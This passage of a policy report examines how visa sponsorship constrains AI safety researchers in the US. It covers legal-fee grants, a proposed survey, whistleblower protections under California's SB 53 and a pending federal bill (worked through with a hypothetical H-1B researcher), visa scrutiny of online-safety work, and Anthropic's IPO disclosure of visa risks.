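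Grants for legal fees are simpler. In The Xylom's *I Have Departed the United States on a One-Way Flight*, the founder of a small newsroom put the legal, travel and visa costs of returning on an O-1 at $8,000 or more, which is about 5 percent of a $150,000 research grant. For an H-1B, the money should normally go to the new employer, because US rules generally require the employer to pay for the petition. Legal fees are rarely the main obstacle, though, and a grant cannot create a job offer or shorten the queue for a green card.

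Small organizations could also share an immigration specialist. *Picture an Astronomer* (2025), a report on keeping talent in astrophysics, recommends that universities or departments employ a visa expert. A specialist who had already obtained cap exemptions for several safety groups would save the next group time.

An AI organization that worries about keeping people against their judgment can leave out contract clauses that make quitting more expensive. In Digiday's *With immigration under fire, visa uncertainty and wait times*, a copywriter described an advertising agency contract that required employees to repay all the visa lawyers' fees if they left in the first year, and half if they left in the second. A new employer's signing bonus can cover such a bill, but a nonprofit is less likely to offer one.

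Early support for a self-petition, which no employer can withdraw, would give researchers the most lasting freedom. *Rethinking immigration policies for STEM doctorates* (Roach and Skrentny, 2021) explains that people with doctorates can apply for permanent residence while on post-study work permission, without first getting an H-1B. An employer can pay for a lawyer, let the researcher publish, and write detailed letters about her work while relations are still good.

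People born in India or China would still wait years for the green card, even in EB-1, and a self-petition doesn't help someone like Nadia until she has a stronger record. A person who has already asked to settle permanently may also have trouble getting a new student or J-1 visa stamp, because those visas require an intention to go home. Employers have a reason to hesitate too, since they would be paying to make it easier for staff to leave.

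Paid time to arrange a transfer would help people sooner. If Nadia's nonprofit gave her 90 days' notice, she could look for another job while still employed and keep the 60-day grace period in reserve. If the government abolishes the grace period, she will have only the notice period to find one. She would have to keep working during that time, because severance pay doesn't extend her status. At her salary, the notice would cost about $30,000. A small nonprofit closing for lack of money couldn't afford this, so a funder might set the money aside when it makes the grant.

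### A survey that could settle the question

A useful survey would cover sponsored researchers, citizens and green card holders at the same organizations, including people who had recently left. It would ask about the three outcomes separately:

- Would you leave your employer within a year if you had a green card tomorrow?
- If someone paid your present salary for any safety research, what would you work on?
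- How likely do you think your organization's main agenda is to succeed, and what did you think when you joined?

The effect of sponsorship would be clearest among people who doubt their organization's agenda. If sponsorship keeps them on it, sponsored doubters should be more likely to still be working on that agenda a year later than doubters with similar jobs and pay who don't need a sponsor. Following people through their green card applications would be even more informative. A researcher who changes her agenda soon after getting a green card was probably waiting for it, especially if colleagues still in the queue don't change theirs.

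The survey would have to be large. Suppose, as in the invented figures above, that ten in 20 doubters would leave if they had green cards but only seven in 20 leave when they need a sponsor. An 80 percent chance of detecting that difference would require about 170 doubters in each group. If a fifth of staff have doubts, that means surveying about 850 sponsored researchers and 850 others. AI safety may not have that many sponsored researchers. A smaller survey could still detect a very strong effect, or be used to estimate how many people would leave based on their own answers.

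An outside body should survey visa-dependent safety staff and keep their answers from employers. A sponsored researcher who says she doubts her organization's agenda and would leave if she could gives her employer a reason to stop sponsoring her.

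## Can a sponsored researcher dissent or report a danger safely?

A sponsored researcher can report a danger, but she risks more than a citizen does. If her employer fires her for it, she can sue for retaliation, but her permission to stay will probably run out long before a court rules. California protects some AI safety staff from retaliation, but no state can extend a worker's immigration status. A federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers has not passed and doesn't mention immigration. Visa holders may also hesitate to criticize the government, since it decides whether they can stay.

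### A dismissal and a claim

Suppose Asha, the H-1B researcher, is still at her San Francisco company in February 2027. She discovers that a new model can substantially help someone make a biological weapon, and that the company left this result out of its published safety report.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| February 1, 2027 | Asha tells her manager in writing |
| March 1 | The company dismisses her and says it is reorganizing |
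| March 15 | She sues for retaliation |
| April 30 | Her 60-day grace period ends |
| May 30 | The company loses its power to cancel her green card petition by withdrawing it |
| 2028 or later | A court decides her claim |

A citizen could take a temporary job and wait for the trial, but Asha needs a new sponsor for any job. If she hasn't found one by April 30, she will probably have to leave the country. She could continue the case from abroad through a lawyer, but giving evidence and paying for the case would be harder.

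Winning would also bring her less. If the court ordered the company to rehire her, the company would first have to petition for her again. A court might limit her back pay too. In 2002 the Supreme Court refused back pay to a man who had never had permission to work in the United States, and an employer could argue that the same reasoning applies after a worker's status ends.

The short deadline weakens her in negotiations. Three more months of employment would cost the company little and might save her status, so she might accept a poor settlement to get them.

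Suppose, hypothetically, that dismissal costs any engineer $60,000 in lost pay, and that a sponsored engineer who has to leave the country loses another $300,000. If one in five dismissed sponsored engineers can't find a new sponsor in time, the group loses $120,000 each on average, twice as much as citizens. If the government abolishes the grace period and they all have to leave, the average rises to $360,000.

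Whistleblowers who are citizens can also lose a great deal. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in vested shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. A company can return shares whenever it chooses, but it needs the government's approval to restore a worker's lapsed immigration status.

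### What the law protects

Three laws in force and one bill are relevant to Asha.

| | H-1B retaliation rule | California's general whistleblower law | California's SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force? | Yes | Yes | Yes, since January 2026 | No, still a bill |
| Whom it protects | Workers who use their rights under the H-1B program | Employees in California | Employees responsible for the most serious safety risks at developers of the most advanced models | Current and former employees and contractors |
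| What they may report | Breaches of the H-1B rules | Violations of any law or regulation | Catastrophic risks and violations of SB 53 | Violations of federal law, poor responses to substantial dangers, and security flaws |
| Main remedies | Back pay and reinstatement | Lost pay and other damages | Court orders and legal fees | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |
| Effect on immigration status | USCIS may excuse a lapse | None | None | None |

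The H-1B rule is the only one that offers help with immigration status. It would protect Asha if she complained that the company was paying her less than it had promised the Labor Department, but not if she reported a dangerous model.

An employer that breaks the rule faces fines and a two-year debarment, according to the U.S. Department of Labor. During that time it can't get new petitions approved, which could hurt Asha's sponsored coworkers. She might hesitate to complain for their sake as well as her own.

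The 2016 Homeland Security rule that created the grace period also covers this kind of retaliation. If a worker has credible documents showing that her employer punished her for reporting an H-1B violation, USCIS may treat her loss of status as the result of extraordinary circumstances. A new employer can then ask the agency to extend her stay despite the lapse. Congress could apply the same approach to people who report dangers from AI.

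### California's protections

California's general whistleblower law is the most important existing protection for staff at leading AI companies, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. The law covers reports to the government and within the company. Its main weakness is that it doesn't cover reports of dangers that involve no lawbreaking, including many that worry AI safety researchers.

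SB 53, passed in 2025, partly fills this gap. It protects reports of a catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. An employee may report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, her managers or colleagues with authority to investigate. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), companies may not use contracts to prevent such reports. A settlement therefore couldn't lawfully stop Asha from going to the attorney general. Neither California law gives her a clear right to go to the press.

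The company might argue that SB 53 doesn't cover Asha. The law protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, but Asha studies the inner workings of models. A colleague who tests models for dangerous abilities would have a much stronger claim. Contractors have no claim under the law because the California Legislature removed them from the bill before it passed.

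Asha's best argument is that the company broke the law. SB 53 requires large developers to publish information about catastrophic risks and forbids misleading statements about them. If the company hid her result, she could claim protection under the general law, whatever her job. California also presumes retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report. The company dismissed her 28 days after her report, so it would have to rebut that presumption.

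Reporting problems is often part of a safety researcher's job. Ganz and Koch (2026) warn in *AI Whistleblowing Law* that some states don't consistently protect reports made as part of regular duties, so an employer can argue that the researcher was only doing her job. California's general whistleblower law explicitly protects such reports.

For a visa holder, the most valuable remedy is a fast one. SB 53 lets an employee ask for a temporary court order while her case continues. If a judge ordered the company to reinstate Asha by April 30, she could probably keep her status, although the company might need to file a new petition if it had already withdrawn the old one. Double damages in 2029 would help her much less. But an early order is hard to get, and 60 days is little time to find a lawyer and persuade a judge.

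SB 53 also requires large developers to let covered staff report anonymously inside the company. The National Law Review notes that the company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report. Anonymity may prevent retaliation, but it can also make retaliation harder to prove. If the company guesses who made the report and dismisses her, she has to show that it knew.

### The federal bill

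The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, would cover more people and more kinds of danger than SB 53. It would protect reports that an employer failed "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Employees could report to their managers, regulators, law enforcement or Congress.

In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) want Congress to delete the words about an appropriate response. As the bill is drafted, a whistleblower would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company handled it badly, and the company could cite almost any response in its defense. They are right that this would be hard to prove, especially for someone who no longer has access to the company's records.

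The procedure is also too slow for a visa holder. Asha would first have to complain to the Labor Department. If the department didn't decide within 180 days, she could sue in federal court. If she complained on March 15, 2027, she couldn't sue until September 11, more than four months after her grace period ended.

The bill forbids employers to discriminate "in any other manner" in the terms of someone's employment. A court might decide that this includes withdrawing a researcher's green card petition out of spite, but the bill gives nobody the power to let her stay in the country.

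The bill was still in a Senate committee in June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. That month two of its sponsors, Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. A draft called the Great American AI Act also contains some protections. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. None of the federal whistleblower proposals appears to have become law by early December.

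### Letting whistleblowers stay

Gitau and colleagues propose adding immigration protection to the federal bill. If an employer withdrew or refused to renew a worker's petition because she had reported a danger, that would count as retaliation. Once she made a credible case to the Department of Homeland Security, the department would have to give her permission to work and protection from deportation for up to two years. It could renew both while her complaint was pending.

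This would solve the main problem in Asha's case, because she would get help when she filed her claim rather than only if she won. It would help Lena, the researcher on an O-1A, even more, since she normally can't start a new job until USCIS approves the new employer's petition.

The wording should focus on whether the dismissal was retaliatory. H-1B employers have to tell the government when a job ends, so a company could claim that it withdrew the petition only because the law required it to. Some people might also report a weak concern just before a layoff to gain two more years in the country. Requiring documents that show the report and what the employer did next would discourage this but wouldn't always prevent it.

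Ganz and Koch suggest a different test, which would give a whistleblower temporary permission to stay if there was reasonable cause to believe that the behavior she reported had occurred. Officials would have to judge a technical dispute about AI quickly, and the test could exclude someone who made an honest mistake. A test based on evidence of retaliation seems fairer and more practical.

### Advice for visa holders

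The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports staff at AI companies, doesn't appear to publish separate advice for visa holders. It offers a list of lawyers, some of whom work for free, and grants for legal defense. Its Third Opinion service lets staff anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. Asha could use it to check whether her concern is sound before she risks her job.

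A whistleblower lawyer may know little about immigration, so a sponsored researcher would need advice on both whistleblower and immigration law. If the danger isn't urgent, she would be safer waiting until another employer has petitioned for her. If it is urgent, she should identify any law the company may have broken, keep a dated record of her report, and not take confidential files she has no right to keep. If the company dismisses her, her lawyer could ask for a later termination date before discussing money.

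### Anthropic's warning

A visa holder may also fear the government. In the filing for its planned stock market listing, published on October 26, 2026, Anthropic wrote that its public positions on AI regulation and safety could lead to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel", as Rahman reported. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also warned of investigations and selective enforcement, but said it expected to keep speaking out on AI policy.

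EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Visa Risks Tied to Its AI Policy Advocacy* (2026) notes that the filing warns of visa risks but identifies no visa action that has taken place. Companies list many possible harms in such filings, partly because investors can sue them for leaving one out, so the warning doesn't show that Anthropic thought visa actions were likely.

But the company had reasons to worry. In a dispute over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's AI without the company's limits, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally given to organizations in hostile countries, and Anthropic sued.

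In June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, and the company took them offline, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic's October filing listed the return of export controls as a risk. Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as an export, unless the person has a green card or another protected status. A sponsored researcher could therefore keep her H-1B but lose access to the model she was hired to study.

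### What visa officers look for

Since 2025 the State Department has required a review of every H-1B applicant's online presence and told applicants to make their social media profiles public. The department says this helps it find inadmissible people, including security threats. A researcher who already has H-1B status faces this review only when she needs a new visa stamp, so she can put it off by not traveling abroad.

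In December 2025 Reuters reported that the State Department had sent visa officers a cable telling them to check H-1B applicants' résumés and LinkedIn profiles for work in fields such as content moderation, fact-checking and online safety. Officers were to seek a refusal if an applicant had helped censor protected speech in the United States.

Social media staff are the obvious targets, but some AI staff do similar work. Someone who decides which political questions a chatbot should refuse to answer could face scrutiny from a visa officer, while a researcher who studies a model's internal workings has less reason to worry. It is unclear whether officers have refused visas to any AI staff on this basis, but the cable gives applicants a reason to describe their work carefully and to avoid jobs that an officer might mistake for censorship.

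### Whom to avoid offending

The employer and the government may want a researcher to keep quiet about different things. Suppose Asha's company is in a public dispute with the administration over AI regulation.

| What Asha does | How the company might react | How the government might react |
|---|---|---|
| Tells her manager that a model is dangerous | Dismiss her or deny her a promotion | It probably won't find out |
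| Reports the danger to a federal agency | Retaliate, perhaps illegally | Welcome evidence against the company |
| Publicly supports the company's call for regulation | Approve | Hold it against her when she next applies for a visa |
| Says nothing | Keep sponsoring her | Have no statement of hers to object to |

A sponsored researcher who reports a danger to a federal agency may want the company to fix one model, while officials may want to use her report in an unrelated dispute. She could instead report to California's attorney general, a lawful recipient under SB 53.

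A sponsored researcher has two reasons to stay silent at a company that agrees with the administration. If she publicly opposed the company's military work, she could offend both her employer and the officials who decide on her visa.

For most researchers, pressure from the employer is probably stronger than pressure from the government. Their managers know what they say at work, and being fired can endanger their immigration status within 60 days. The government is less likely to notice any one researcher, but its decisions are harder to escape. Courts rarely review a visa refusal, and a new employer can't help much if the government objects to something the researcher wrote.

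Changing employers would help, however, if the government targeted a company's staff because of the company's politics. Sponsorship normally gives researchers a reason to stay, but visa actions against Anthropic's staff would give even those who agree with its views on safety a reason to leave.
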